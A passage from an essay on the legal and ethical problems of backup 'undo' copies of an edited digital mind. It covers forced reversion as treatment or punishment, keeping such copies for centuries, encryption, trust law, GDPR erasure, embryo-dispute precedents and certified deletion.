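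2. The drugs are substantially likely to make the defendant competent, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that undermine his defence.
3. No less intrusive treatment is likely to work about as well.
4. The drugs are medically appropriate for him.

The Court thought such cases might be rare, and said judges should usually first consider whether there was another reason to medicate the defendant, such as dangerousness, as in *Harper*.

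These tests depend on the doctors being honest. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with mental illnesses, and courts confined them in hospitals. One common diagnosis was "sluggish schizophrenia", which didn't require hallucinations or any other obvious sign of psychosis. Doctors could count a wish to reform society as a symptom, and when a patient renounced his views, they often treated it as a sign of recovery.

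In 1969, psychiatrists in Tashkent examined Pyotr Grigorenko, a Soviet general who defended the rights of the Crimean Tatars, and found him sane. Later that year, a Moscow institute overruled them, and he spent several years in psychiatric hospitals. American psychiatrists examined him after he left the country and found no mental illness. Semyon Gluzman, a young Soviet psychiatrist who had helped write an independent report reaching the same conclusion, spent seven years in a labour camp.

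Drugs and confinement often failed to change dissidents' opinions, but reversion would be much more reliable. Suppose Ines joins an opposition party in the second year after her edit, and the government holds a copy of her from before she took any interest in politics. It could restore that copy without persuading or frightening her, and the restored Ines would sincerely tell reporters that she had no complaints. Grigorenko survived to be examined again, but nobody could examine the edited Ines unless somebody had saved a copy of her.

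### Treatment, punishment and evidence

A court couldn't properly order reversion as treatment for the Ines who ignored her friend's letter, because she is neither ill nor dangerous. But suppose she had edited out her capacity for guilt instead, then seriously injured someone and gone to prison. A prison committee might call her condition a mental illness and note that a healthy version of her was available. Under *Harper*, her ability to reason wouldn't necessarily protect her from forced reversion.

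The committee's case would be weakest on her medical interest. Antipsychotic drugs can do lasting harm, but a prisoner who takes them still exists afterwards, and doctors can stop giving them. Reversion shuts down the mind it is meant to treat. Philosophers dispute whether that kills her, but either way a court shouldn't force it on her as treatment. The court could instead keep her in prison, where she couldn't hurt the public, and offer her a smaller edit that restored her sense of guilt.

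Applying *Sell* to reversion would have a strange result. If Ines committed the crime after her edit, reversion would give the court a competent defendant who had not yet committed it. If she committed it before the edit, the earlier Ines might remember the crime and understand the trial. Even then, the third condition should lead the court to look for a way to repair the edited Ines's understanding without replacing her.

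A state could also use reversion as punishment, which wouldn't require a diagnosis. It could restore a burglar from a backup made the week before he first considered burglary, and some people might think this humane because it could reduce the need for prisons. But reversion would stop the man who committed the crime and replace him with an earlier version, who would lose several years of his life for something he didn't remember doing. The government could deny that anyone had died, even though it had carried out what amounted to a death sentence.

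Prosecutors might instead want the undo copy as evidence. Suppose Ines witnessed a fraud and later edited out the memory. Prosecutors could ask to read the file, as they would read a diary, or to wake the earlier Ines and question her. They would never need to revert the edited Ines, because the earlier one could answer just as well on a separate machine while the edited Ines went on with her life.

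Questioning her would still be much more intrusive than reading a diary. An investigator could rewind her after each refusal until she told him what he wanted. If the edited Ines was the suspect, the parties would also dispute whether the earlier Ines was being made to testify against herself. Prosecutors would want to treat the two as one person when charging the edited Ines with an old crime, but as two people when calling the earlier one as a witness, and the court should make them choose one position.

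### Keeping the state from using the copy

The most direct protection is to give no custodian a key it can use alone. Microsoft can't give the police a key it never received, and neither could a public archive that stored only encrypted files. But Britain's order to Apple targeted this kind of design, so the safeguard needs a law that forbids the government from ordering its removal. The law should also make the safeguard the default, since many people will never change the setting.

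Ines could divide her key among people in different countries. *Microsoft is Giving the FBI BitLocker Keys* (Schneier, 2026) criticised Microsoft's arrangement, and a reader responded by suggesting that key shares be placed in several hostile jurisdictions. If five people in five countries each held a share, and any three shares could open the copy, no government could open it by giving orders only to people on its own territory. The holders would have to be independent, because five offices of one company might all obey the same head office, and Britain's first order to Apple covered users everywhere.

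This would also slow down legitimate requests. If the friend's letter arrived during a diplomatic quarrel, three holders might need permission from three governments before they could consult the earlier Ines. It wouldn't protect the running Ines either. A government that controlled her machine could still stop her or edit her again, though it couldn't bring back the earlier, more obedient version.

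A ban on reversion as a penalty is worth having, but the Soviet example shows how easily a government could evade it by describing the penalty as treatment. The ban should therefore cover any reversion the state seeks against a competent person's wishes, whatever the state calls it. It should also cover reversion in plea bargains, because a defendant who accepts it to avoid thirty years in prison has not meaningfully consented.

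Ines would also need a lawyer independent of the state and the custodian before anybody touched the copy. Harper had only a lay adviser, and a committee of prison staff decided his case. The earlier Ines should have a separate lawyer, since she may want to be restored and the edited Ines doesn't. If the government has a good reason to keep an order secret from Ines, it should at least have to disclose the order to a lawyer who can oppose it for her. Independent experts can't do much if the state can imprison them for disagreeing, as happened to Gluzman.

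### A mind edited under duress

A strict ban on reverting competent people who object would also protect criminals who force changes on a mind. Bostrom and Shulman warn that criminals might do this to exploit the mind. Suppose a gang threatens Ines's friends until she agrees to an edit that makes her devoted to the gang. When the police find her, she is competent and cheerful, and she refuses reversion. Under the ban, nobody could undo the edit once it took effect.

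This is a good objection, and an exception for duress would be just as useful to a dishonest government, which could claim that foreign agents had brainwashed every dissident. The exception should therefore depend on how the edit happened, whatever she now believes. Evidence might include threatening messages, payments, or records showing who controlled the machine. The undo copy could also help, because if she made it just before the edit, the earlier Ines would know whether anyone was threatening her.

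Even proof of duress wouldn't settle what to do with the edited Ines, who didn't threaten anyone and may have lived for years since the edit. The police could restore the earlier Ines beside her, with her own home and money, which would rescue the person the gang attacked without shutting down the edited one. A ban on forced reversion should allow this. It would be unsatisfactory in some ways, since the gang would keep a devoted follower and the earlier Ines might find it horrible to share the world with her. If the edited Ines went on to commit crimes for the gang, the state could arrest her as it would anyone else.

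A harder question is whether a court should ever go further and order reversion. The case for it would be strongest if Ines were rescued within hours of the edit, when the edited Ines had hardly begun a life of her own and reversion would erase very little. It could also help if Ines had written, before any threat, that she wanted to be reverted after a forced edit. A court could then require clear proof of the duress, hear both lawyers, and save a copy of the edited Ines before stopping her. If two years had passed since the edit, the court should leave her running.

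## Whether a custodian can last for centuries

Every arrangement so far assumes that the custodian will still exist when somebody needs the copy. Ines doesn't age, so she could discover three hundred years later that her edit was a mistake. By then her lawyer, her storage company and the country whose courts enforced her trust may all be gone.

For Ines's backup to last, the bits must stay intact, and someone must have a machine and software that can run them, the keys, and enough money to pay for all this. An institution must also still honour what it promised her. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights, for example, is certain to cover only the company's own lifetime.

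### The arithmetic of survival

If a custodian has a 1% chance of failing each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If five independent custodians each keep a complete copy, the chance that all of them fail within the century is (1 − 0.366)^5, or about 10%, so the chance that at least one survives is about 90%. Over 1,000 years, each custodian's chance of surviving falls to about 0.004%, and the chance that at least one of the five survives falls to about 0.02%.

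Adding more custodians barely helps over such a long time. Ines would need about 16,000 of them to have an even chance that one lasted 1,000 years. Replacing the ones that fail works much better. The survivors could check on each other at fixed intervals and give a new copy to a replacement for each one that has failed.

| Time between checks | Chance that a copy exists after 1,000 years |
|---|---|
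| No checks | 0.02% |
| 100 years | 34% |
| 50 years | 82% |
| 10 years | 99.9% |
| 1 year | 99.99999% |

The last two rows are too optimistic because they are calculated as if custodians fail independently. If a war or a new law has even a 0.1% chance each year of destroying all five copies at once, the backup's chance of lasting 1,000 years can't exceed 37%, however often the custodians check.

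The key is more likely to be lost than the file, because any one custodian can supply the file, but opening it takes three of the five people who hold key shares. If each holder also has a 1% yearly chance of failing and nobody replaces them, the chance that at least three remain after a century is only 26%. The chance that both the file and the key survive is about 23%.

### Finding damage and repairing it

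Librarians already run a system of mutual checks called LOCKSS, which stands for "lots of copies keep stuff safe". CLOCKSS, an archive of scholarly publications that uses it, had 12 computers in its network around 2014. They check each other's files as follows:

1. One computer picks a collection at random, invites a random sample of the others to vote on it, and sends each voter a fresh random number.
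2. Each voter adds a random number of its own and calculates a fingerprint of each file combined with both numbers.
3. The first computer does the same calculation on its own files and compares the results.
4. If one of its files differs from the consensus, it requests a new copy from a voter that agreed with the consensus, then checks the new copy too.

The random numbers prevent a voter that has lost the file from resending an old fingerprint. Each computer checked its copy of a collection about once every 100 days, so one of the 12 copies was checked roughly every eight days.

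The same checks would work on Ines's encrypted file, and another CLOCKSS rule would protect her from theft. A computer sends a repair of restricted material only if it has a record that the requester once had the same content. A thief therefore couldn't get her copy just by claiming that his own was damaged. But voting can fail if most of the copies are wrong, so Ines should publish the file's fingerprint before the edit. One honest custodian could then prove that the others had altered their copies.

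LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* warns that a single organisation, administrator or piece of software that controls every copy puts them all at risk at once. It also cautions against relying on archives that nobody touches until an emergency. An undo copy is such an archive, so regular fingerprint checks are especially important.

### Glass plates and missing machines

Custodians also have to keep moving data to new equipment, because magnetic tapes and hard disks degrade after a few years or decades, according to Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026). Microsoft has developed an alternative in which a laser writes hundreds of layers of data inside a piece of glass 2 mm thick, and a microscope reads them. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* reports that the method now works in the ordinary glass used for oven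 doors, and that accelerated ageing tests suggest the data would last at least 10,000 years. That figure is extrapolated from those tests, but 1,000 years would be enough for Ines.

Writing data to glass is slow: filling a 4.8-terabyte piece takes more than 18 days, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's latest glass storage breakthrough promises to hold data for 10,000 years*. If Ines's copy filled 1,000 terabytes (a guess, since nobody knows how large a digital mind would be), one machine would need more than ten years to write it. There is also no finished product yet. Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, described the research as complete and the path to commercialisation as "gated only by the laser".

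Black, who led the project, told Physics World that archives need media that can survive "benign neglect". Such media would help Ines, because a glass plate in a cupboard could survive even if her storage company went bankrupt and nobody paid the bills for thirty years. Whoever found the plate would still need a microscope, software to decode the image, and a computer that could run her. She could include readable plans for a very simple computer and a program that makes it imitate her original hardware, so that engineers would only have to rebuild the simple computer.

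### Upheavals on a faster clock

A 1% yearly failure rate may be far too low if society speeds up. Bostrom and Shulman consider what would happen if wars, revolutions and confiscations were as frequent as they have been historically, but per year as fast digital minds experience it. Anyone who wanted to live a normal human lifespan would then have to survive an implausibly large number of them.

If most of society ran 1,000 times faster than a human brain, a thousand years of history would fit into one calendar year. A custodian with a 1% chance of failing in each of those thousand years would have only a 0.004% chance of lasting the calendar year. A fast mind would see about as many upheavals in its lifetime as people do now, but a stored copy doesn't run, so it would have to survive every upheaval that happens while it is in storage.

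The custodians would also have to speed up, checking the copies every three or four days to match the ten-year checks in the table. At the old CLOCKSS rate of once every 100 days, about 270 years of history would pass between checks.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that security would require extremely stable peace and economic protections. They also point out that an attacker could replace a population of digital minds and keep the hardware running for its own benefit, which makes conquest more tempting. Ines's custodians can replace a failed storage company, but they can't do much to prevent a conquest.

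### Encryption that ages

A copy that lasts for centuries also has to stay secret that long. NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* explains that an adversary can store encrypted data now and decrypt it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. A thief who copied Ines's encrypted file in the tenth year might be able to run her in the sixtieth.

*Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard* (Smith, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary encryption relies on the unproven assumption that certain problems are hard, and that people have broken several methods experts once trusted. Custodians can re-encrypt the file with a newer method, but that doesn't protect a copy someone has already stolen. Ines would do better to encrypt the file in several layers from the start, using unrelated methods. If she combined them properly, a thief would have to break every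 layer.

Recent results show how quickly confidence in cryptography can change. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind the US standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that breaking these standards with this attack would take vastly more computation than with older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. It would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

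The new attack matters mainly for much larger systems. A structured lattice has k components, each of size n. For a fixed k, the attack's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and increase k for more security. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) therefore advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now.

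CIRG expects the attack to improve, but doesn't know whether any improvement will threaten the standards. Anthropic found no better attack that uses ordinary computers, and no better attack on unstructured lattices. Its other results strengthened the theoretical foundations of unstructured lattices. CIRG recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations and building systems in which any one method is easy to replace.

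On December 3, NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in its standards but urged organisations to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order had already brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. If a plan for the next decade can change by five years, nobody can responsibly promise Ines that a particular cipher will last three hundred years.

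Secret sharing doesn't have this weakness, because a thief with too few shares can't learn anything about the secret, however powerful their computer is. But if Ines splits only the key into shares, a thief can still attack the encrypted file directly. To protect the file from any future computer, she would have to split the whole file into shares.

That would take a lot of storage and data transfer. Smith and colleagues explain that each share must be as large as the original file, and that every holder must send data to every other holder to refresh the shares. With five holders, each refresh would take 20 transmissions, each as large as the file. The file would also be less likely to survive a century if lost shares were not replaced. Its chance would fall from 90% to 26%, because three of the five shares would have to survive, rather than one of five complete copies.

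Shares also have to be sent, and the encryption that normally protects internet traffic relies on math problems being hard to solve. Someone could record the shares in transit and decrypt them later if those problems become solvable, so Ines might prefer couriers with locked boxes. Glass is awkward for shares that holders must erase, because it preserves old data so well that someone would have to crush the plates after every refresh.

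### The vault at Chatsworth

Cryonics organisations have tried to look after people indefinitely, and most of the first attempts failed. In 1979, a lawyer for relatives of one patient led journalists into a cemetery vault in Chatsworth, California, where the Cryonics Society of California was supposed to be keeping nine people in liquid nitrogen. According to *A History of Cryonics*, all nine had thawed and were badly decomposed. The families sued the funeral director, who had insurance, and Robert Nelson, who ran the society and had no money.

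A New York cryonics organisation closed in 1974 after health officials threatened to fine it $1,000 a day, and its three patients went back to their families. Of 17 people frozen between 1967 and 1973, only one, James Bedford, remains in liquid nitrogen. This record is useful because it includes the failures, but it may be a poor guide to what a large archive could do, since these were small, early organisations.

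In 1997, Alcor, a later cryonics organisation, reduced the financial risk by separating the money for long-term storage from its operating funds and putting it in a Patient Care Trust with its own board. The trust is now irrevocable. Each patient pays a lump sum into it, so relatives don't have to keep paying. *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor* explains that the interest is meant to cover storage for as long as necessary. In 2022, $115,000 of the $200,000 minimum for preserving a whole body went to the trust, according to Alcor's *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums*.

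Even so, by 2010 Alcor was withdrawing an unsustainable 5% a year from the trust because some patients had paid too little, according to *Cryopreservation funding and inflation*. The paper warns that such a shortage can go unnoticed for years. A fund that earns 2% a year above inflation, spends 5% of its balance in the first year, and then raises its spending with inflation will run out in about 26 years, though it can pay every bill for most of that time.

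### Franklin's two centuries

Two funds that Benjamin Franklin created lasted much longer. In a 1789 addition to his will, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend at 5% interest to young married tradesmen who had completed apprenticeships. He calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 in a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and leave the rest for another hundred years, when it would reach a little over £4 million.

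In 1990, at the end of the funds' second century, Boston's had about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. Franklin had forecast more than $7 million for each, at that year's exchange rate. Much of the difference between the two funds must have come from how people managed them, since they started with the same amount and nearly identical instructions.

The money outlasted its original purpose. As apprenticeships declined, there were fewer suitable borrowers, and the managers invested the money elsewhere. The same could happen to Ines's fund. In 2300, its trustees might still be investing it prudently, long after everyone had forgotten what they were supposed to ask the woman in storage.

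Franklin's funds also had advantages that hers would lack. They belonged to cities, which stood to receive a large payment, and they served the public. Charitable trusts can generally last forever, but the law has traditionally limited how long private ones can last. Under the common law rule against perpetuities, a future interest in a trust is valid only if it must either definitely become someone's or fail within 21 years after the death of a person alive when the trust began. The rule stops the dead from controlling property indefinitely, but it might not do so if the person whose death starts the 21 years could be a digital mind who never aged.

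In 2009, England replaced this calculation with a fixed period of 125 years for most new trusts. Many American states allow 90 years as an alternative to the traditional period. Nevada allows 365 years and Utah 1,000, and South Dakota has abolished the rule. Wealthy families use these laws to create dynasty trusts, and revival trusts are a variation of these, according to Bloomberg Government. A trust with a purpose but no beneficiary may face a shorter limit, such as the 21 years in the standard version of the Uniform Trust Code.

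A custodian permitted to last 1,000 years may not survive that long. Utah has been a state only since 1896, and *Ensuring Your Second Life with Bitcoin* points out that very few governments survive for a millennium. It advises spreading assets among many legal and technical arrangements and expecting most of them to fail.

### Very old firms

In *How to Sustain an Organization for Over a Century*, More (2020) looks to long-lived companies for ideas about keeping cryonics organisations going. Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder, traced its history to the year 578 and remained independent until 2006, when it was deep in debt and another construction company took over its business.

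Lists of centuries-old firms are misleading because they leave out the firms that failed. Suppose 100,000 companies start in the same year, and each has a 1% chance of failing every year, however well anyone runs it. After 500 years, about 660 will remain through luck alone. A researcher could interview all 660 owners about why their firms survived and learn nothing that would help another firm last.

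Firms that have lasted for centuries may well have better habits than those that failed, such as avoiding debt. Checking this would require comparing them with failed firms from the same period, many of which left few records. Even a firm that survives may not keep its promises. It could sell its storage business to a stranger, or decide after two hundred years to stop storing minds.

### Who pays and who notices

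Suppose it costs $2,000 a year to store and check Ines's copy. A fund that earned 2% above inflation would need about $100,000 to cover this indefinitely. She should put in more, because replacing a failed custodian will cost extra and somebody will eventually have to rebuild the machine that runs her.

Too much money causes a different problem. If $100,000 grew 2% a year faster than inflation after all expenses, it would be worth about $38 million in today's money after 300 years. *Ensuring Your Second Life with Bitcoin* warns that money reserved for a frozen person's revival could turn that person into an asset. Ines's custodians would control this fortune for as long as she stayed asleep. She could remove much of the temptation to leave her asleep by having anything above fifty years' expenses go to a fund for other stored minds.

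Making sure that somebody notices a failure is harder. The earlier Ines can't complain, the edited Ines doesn't care, and her friends may be dead. Before the edit, Ines could pick several thousand random numbers, combine each one with the encrypted file, calculate the fingerprint of each combination, and give an auditor the list of numbers and fingerprints. Every year the auditor would send each custodian an unused number and ask for the matching fingerprint. A custodian that had lost the file couldn't answer correctly, so the auditor could detect the loss without having a copy. If custodians re-encrypted the file, they would need to prepare a new list.

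The auditor could fail too, and so could any auditor Ines hired to watch the first. She would be safer in a large archive where thousands of other people also kept copies, because many of them would be awake and would have their own reasons to check whether the archive was still working.

### An undo after three hundred years

Suppose all of this succeeds, and a custodian opens the copy after three centuries. Reverting to it would erase three hundred years of the edited Ines's life. It is hard to imagine a mistake about friendship that would justify this, and by then she would probably have new friends who would miss her.

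The custodian could restore the earlier Ines beside her instead. But if the old friends were human, they would be long dead. The earlier Ines would wake still attached to them and learn she had missed the rest of their lives. She might also need to learn a new language and find a way to earn a living. Restoring her could still be worthwhile, especially if the edited Ines had died and no newer backup survived, but it would no longer undo what the edit did to her friendships.

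Ines could therefore let the custodian's authority narrow over time. She might allow reversion for the first few years, and restoration beside the edited Ines while any of the named friends was alive. After that, the custodian could restore the copy only if no other version of her survived. If her friends are human, the undo copy would mostly be needed within the first few decades. Over thirty years, at least one of five custodians would survive 99.9% of the time, even without replacements. Someone would still need to maintain the key, because at least three of its five holders would remain only 89% of the time.

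## Demanding the deletion of one's own backup

If custodians can preserve Ines's undo copy for decades, they can also protect it from anyone who wants it destroyed, and the person most likely to want that is the edited Ines. Suppose that in the third year after the edit, she asks the storage companies and the panel to destroy every copy of the file. She is calm and competent, and she has thought about it for months.

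### Why she might want it gone

She might fear that thieves will wake the copy and question it, or that a guardian or government will use it to revert her by force. She might want privacy, because the copy contains everything her old friends ever told her. Or she might want the change to be final, because her new partner may hesitate to plan a life with someone whom four panel members could replace with her backup.

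Measures short of deletion would deal with much of this. If thieves are collecting key shares, the panel can refresh the shares. If Ines fears being reverted, the panel can keep the key that opens her backup and destroy its second key, which controls the device that pauses her. The panel could then still consult the earlier Ines or restore her beside the edited one, but it couldn't replace the edited one with her. A government that controlled the edited Ines's machine could still do that.

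Giving the edited Ines finality is harder. Even if she is never reverted, a custodian could one day run the backup, creating a second woman with her name, her memories and perhaps a claim to half her money. The edited Ines may not want that woman to exist, and only deleting the backup would guarantee that she never does.

The first argument against deletion is that Ines made the copy in case her edited self didn't want to go back. If custodians delete the copy on request, the safeguard lasts only until the edited Ines asks.

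The stored Ines may also have a claim. She wouldn't feel the deletion, but killing a patient under deep anaesthesia is unacceptable even though the patient wouldn't feel it. The comparison is imperfect because nobody else is carrying on the patient's life, whereas the edited Ines keeps most of what the undo copy contains, such as her childhood memories and sense of humour. Deletion would destroy only the old attachment and the person who would act on it.

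Her claim to have the backup deleted should therefore be weaker the more the edit took away. A copy from before the edit has a strong claim to be kept if the edit removed her love for her children, but a weak one if it only changed her taste in music.

### A right to leave for good

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest a right that might seem to support the edited Ines. They write that because it is easy to "resurrect" a digital person from a saved copy, society might consider a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would mean banning anyone from reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded. They offer the idea tentatively, in a single sentence, and add that they don't favour granting as many rights as possible, because some could make it easier for AI systems to take power.

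Without the ban, a digital worker's resignation might achieve nothing, because her employer could load a backup made before she resigned and put it to work instead.

Deletion would also protect the earlier Ines if she told a custodian during a consultation that she never wanted anyone to wake her again, because it would be the surest way to respect her refusal. In a comment on *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, a reader warns that if the file is kept, the police may want to revive someone despite her "Do Not Restore" order, because they suspect she was murdered or because she has evidence about a crime.

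The edited Ines is in a different position. Nobody is proposing to reload her. The copy she wants to destroy has never objected to anything, and it holds a version of her that wanted custodians to keep it.

The ban has a loophole, though, and closing it could help the edited Ines. Suppose an employer saves a copy of a worker at nine o'clock, and at ten the worker says she never wants to be run again. The employer could reload the nine o'clock file, which contains no objection. To prevent this, the ban must also cover earlier saved states. The edited Ines could then argue that her own objection covers the copy from before her edit.

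But the nine o'clock worker has the same values as the ten o'clock one and would almost certainly refuse for the same reasons if she knew what had happened. The earlier Ines might well disagree with the edited one, because the edit changed what she cared about. A refusal should therefore cover only the earlier copies made since the last edit to the person's motives. This rule is rough, since values also change without edits, but a custodian could apply it.

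### Article 17 and data left in backups

European law already lets people demand the destruction of information about themselves. Article 17 of the EU's data protection law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires an organisation to erase someone's personal data "without undue delay" on any of six grounds:

- It no longer needs the data for the original purpose.
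- The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for keeping the data.
- The person objects, and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue. (An objection to direct marketing always succeeds.)
- The organisation used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- The organisation collected the data when offering an online service to a child.

Five exceptions let an organisation keep data that it needs for freedom of expression, a legal duty or public task, public health, legal claims, or archives and research that erasure would seriously impair.

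The edited Ines would probably withdraw her consent. The storage company might reply that it has another legal basis, such as protecting the vital interests of another person, if the stored Ines counts as one. It could also say it still needs the copy for its original purpose, since the edit can be undone. If a friend had sued to have the earlier Ines restored, the company could rely on the exception for legal claims.

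Regulators disagree about how quickly organisations must erase ordinary records from backups. In Britain, the ICO's *Right to erasure* gives an organisation a month to respond to a request, but accepts that data may stay in a backup until the next scheduled overwriting. The organisation must put that data "beyond use" in the meantime. Poland's regulator, UODO, is stricter. Its *Usuwanie danych z kopii zapasowych systemów informatycznych* (2025) says organisations must erase data from backups too, and that difficulty in removing a single record doesn't exempt them. It quotes government advice that an organisation can restore the backup, delete the record and back up what remains.

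These rules treat a backup as a leftover from the live system, but Ines's request is about the backup itself. Putting it beyond use would protect her privacy if she trusted the company, but it wouldn't make her change final. If she wanted to erase only one embarrassing memory, the Polish method would be a problem because removing a memory from the copy would edit the earlier Ines without her consent, whereas removing a customer from a database doesn't change the other customers' records.

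In 2025, thirty-two European authorities investigated how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), which combines the results, rates overall compliance as "average". Half of the authorities that responded were concerned about backups. Many organisations had no specific procedure for them, and some waited for a new backup to overwrite the old one. Others claimed to have anonymised data when they had only masked part of it.

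The law allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EDPB's examples are much smaller. A Finnish parking company was fined €75,000, partly for keeping data it no longer needed, and a court reduced the fine to €70,000. The Dutch authority fined another company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests. Fines this small might not deter someone who wanted to keep a valuable mind in secret.

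### Is a stored mind its successor's data?

Article 17 doesn't yet protect Ines, because the regulation covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. EU governments want to keep that definition in a planned revision of the bloc's digital laws, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026). Suppose a later law extends the regulation to digital minds.

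The undo copy would then contain much of the edited Ines's personal data, since it records her past. It would also contain her friends' data and, if the earlier Ines is a separate person, that Ines's data too. The same information can relate to more than one person. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU's highest court held that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data even though they were also information about the examiner.

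Courts can sometimes divide shared data or hide part of it. They couldn't do that here, because erasing the backup at the edited Ines's request would leave nothing of the earlier Ines.

A court could instead decide that the edit ended the earlier Ines's life, but this would leave her with even less protection. In *From bones to bytes*, Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues (2025) find that neither the data protection regulation nor the EU's AI Act extends rights to the dead. They propose advance instructions about personal data, and a right to have a "digital human twin" (a detailed digital representation of a person) continued or erased. Even that right wouldn't settle Ines's case, because the earlier Ines would choose continuation and the edited Ines would choose erasure.

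The most sensible view seems to be that a stored mind contains its successor's personal data but is more than that data. The edited Ines should have a say in who reads the file, but her privacy alone shouldn't entitle her to destroy it, just as it doesn't entitle her to make her old friends forget her.

### Frozen embryos and two claimants

The closest legal model comes from disputes between separated couples over their frozen embryos. Both partners have a claim to something in storage that could become a person, and often one wants it destroyed. American courts have taken three main approaches.

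Some courts enforce a couple's original agreement about their embryos. In *Kass v. Kass* (1998), New York's highest court held a couple to forms that gave their embryos to research if they couldn't agree, even though the wife wanted to use them. A court taking this approach would hold the edited Ines to her earlier instruction to keep the copy. But in *A.Z. v. B.Z.* (2000), the highest court in Massachusetts said it would not enforce an agreement that made someone a parent against his will. A judge might likewise enforce Ines's instruction to keep the copy but not an instruction to revert her.

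Other courts balance the two people's interests if no agreement settles the matter. Mandy and Drake Rooks had six embryos in storage when they divorced. According to midpage's *In re Marriage of Rooks*, she wanted to keep them for a future pregnancy, he wanted to discard them, and their clinic's forms left the decision to the divorce court. In its 2018 decision, the Colorado Supreme Court treated the right to have children and the right to avoid having them as equally important. It told judges to consider how each person wants to use the embryos, whether the one who wants a child could have one another way, why the couple created the embryos, how much hardship unwanted parenthood would cause, and whether either person is using the embryos as leverage. Judges may not consider whether someone can afford a child or how many children they already have.

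These factors suit Ines's case quite well. A judge could ask whether an unedited copy of her is already running, since deleting the backup would then destroy less that is unique. The judge could also ask how much it would harm the edited Ines to coexist with her earlier self, but shouldn't consider which of them earns more.

It is hard to predict how a judge will balance such interests. In *In re Marriage of Fabos* (Colorado Lawyer, 2022), a trial court gave two embryos to a wife who wanted to donate them to another couple. Her husband objected, and an appeals court ordered the trial court to reconsider under the *Rooks* test. In *Elken v. Bain* (Colorado Lawyer), Rachael Elken wanted to use four embryos to become a genetic parent. The trial court gave more weight to her former partner's interest in deciding about his own reproduction, and ordered an anonymous donation to another couple.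 An appeals court upheld that order in October 2025, in an opinion by Brown (2025).

A clear instruction would reduce this uncertainty for Ines. The Maryland courts also look first for a prior agreement and then balance interests, but they take special care with standard forms supplied by someone else. Ines should therefore write her own instruction instead of ticking a box on the storage company's form.

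The third approach requires both people to agree now, whatever they signed before. In *In re Marriage of Witten* (2003), Iowa's highest court held that nobody could use or destroy a couple's embryos until both consented. In the meantime, whoever opposed destruction would have to pay for storage. Colorado rejected this approach, according to LexPlug's *In re Marriage of Rooks*. Its drawback is that the person who wants to keep the embryos in storage can do so by refusing to agree to anything else. The stored Ines would stay in storage without refusing anything, because she can't consent unless somebody wakes her. Still, the rule about costs is fair, and the edited Ines shouldn't have to pay to store a copy she wants to destroy.

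The comparison with embryos fails because one of the claimants in Ines's case is the stored backup itself. In an embryo dispute, both claimants can speak in court, and the embryo has never wanted anything. Ines's backup has already said what she wants, which gives her a stronger claim to be kept than an embryo has.

### Destroying the file or the key

If everyone agrees to delete the copy, the simplest method is to overwrite the file with zeros or random data. This is fairly reliable on a magnetic disk, but a solid-state drive moves data around to reduce wear, so old data may survive in places that ordinary commands don't reach. The custodians would also need to find every duplicate, including any in routine backups of their own servers.

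Destroying the key is usually better than deleting the files, because it makes every encrypted duplicate unreadable at once, including forgotten ones. Suppose five companies each hold the encrypted file, and each has a 10% chance of secretly keeping it. The chance that at least one does is 41%. If the panel's five members each have the same 10% chance of secretly keeping a key share, the copy stays readable only if at least three of them do, and the chance of that is 0.9%.

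Destroying the key doesn't help if somebody has already made an unencrypted copy or later breaks the encryption, so the edited Ines would have to accept that her earlier self might still be recoverable.

### Why a custodian can't prove deletion

The EDPB tells organisations to verify that they have erased data and to be able to demonstrate the erasure. A company can show an auditor its procedures, logs and destroyed disks, but it usually can't prove that no copy exists.

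A dishonest company can copy the file, hide the copy, and then delete the original exactly as an honest company would, so it will pass any test the auditor devises. Fingerprint checks can't rule this out, because they can only show that a custodian still has a file.

A sealed device with a known amount of memory is a partial exception. The auditor can fill all of that memory with random data and have the device send the data back. If it succeeds, it had no room left for the old file. But this test can't show whether other devices hold a copy.

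Quantum physics offers a stronger guarantee, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam, 2020) uses this fact in a scheme that stores information in qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. A qubit can store a 0 or 1 in either of two ways, "straight" or "diagonal". Measuring it in the matching way reveals the bit, but measuring it in the other way gives a random answer and destroys the original value.

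In simplified form, Ines could use the scheme like this:

1. She prepares a long row of qubits containing random bits, some straight and some diagonal, and keeps the pattern secret.
2. She turns the straight bits into a mask, uses it to scramble her secret, and gives the custodian the scrambled secret and all the qubits.
3. To delete the secret, the custodian measures every qubit diagonally and sends the results to an auditor who knows the pattern. This destroys the straight bits.
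4. The auditor checks the results for the qubits that were diagonal from the start. If they match, the custodian can no longer recover the secret, even with the pattern.

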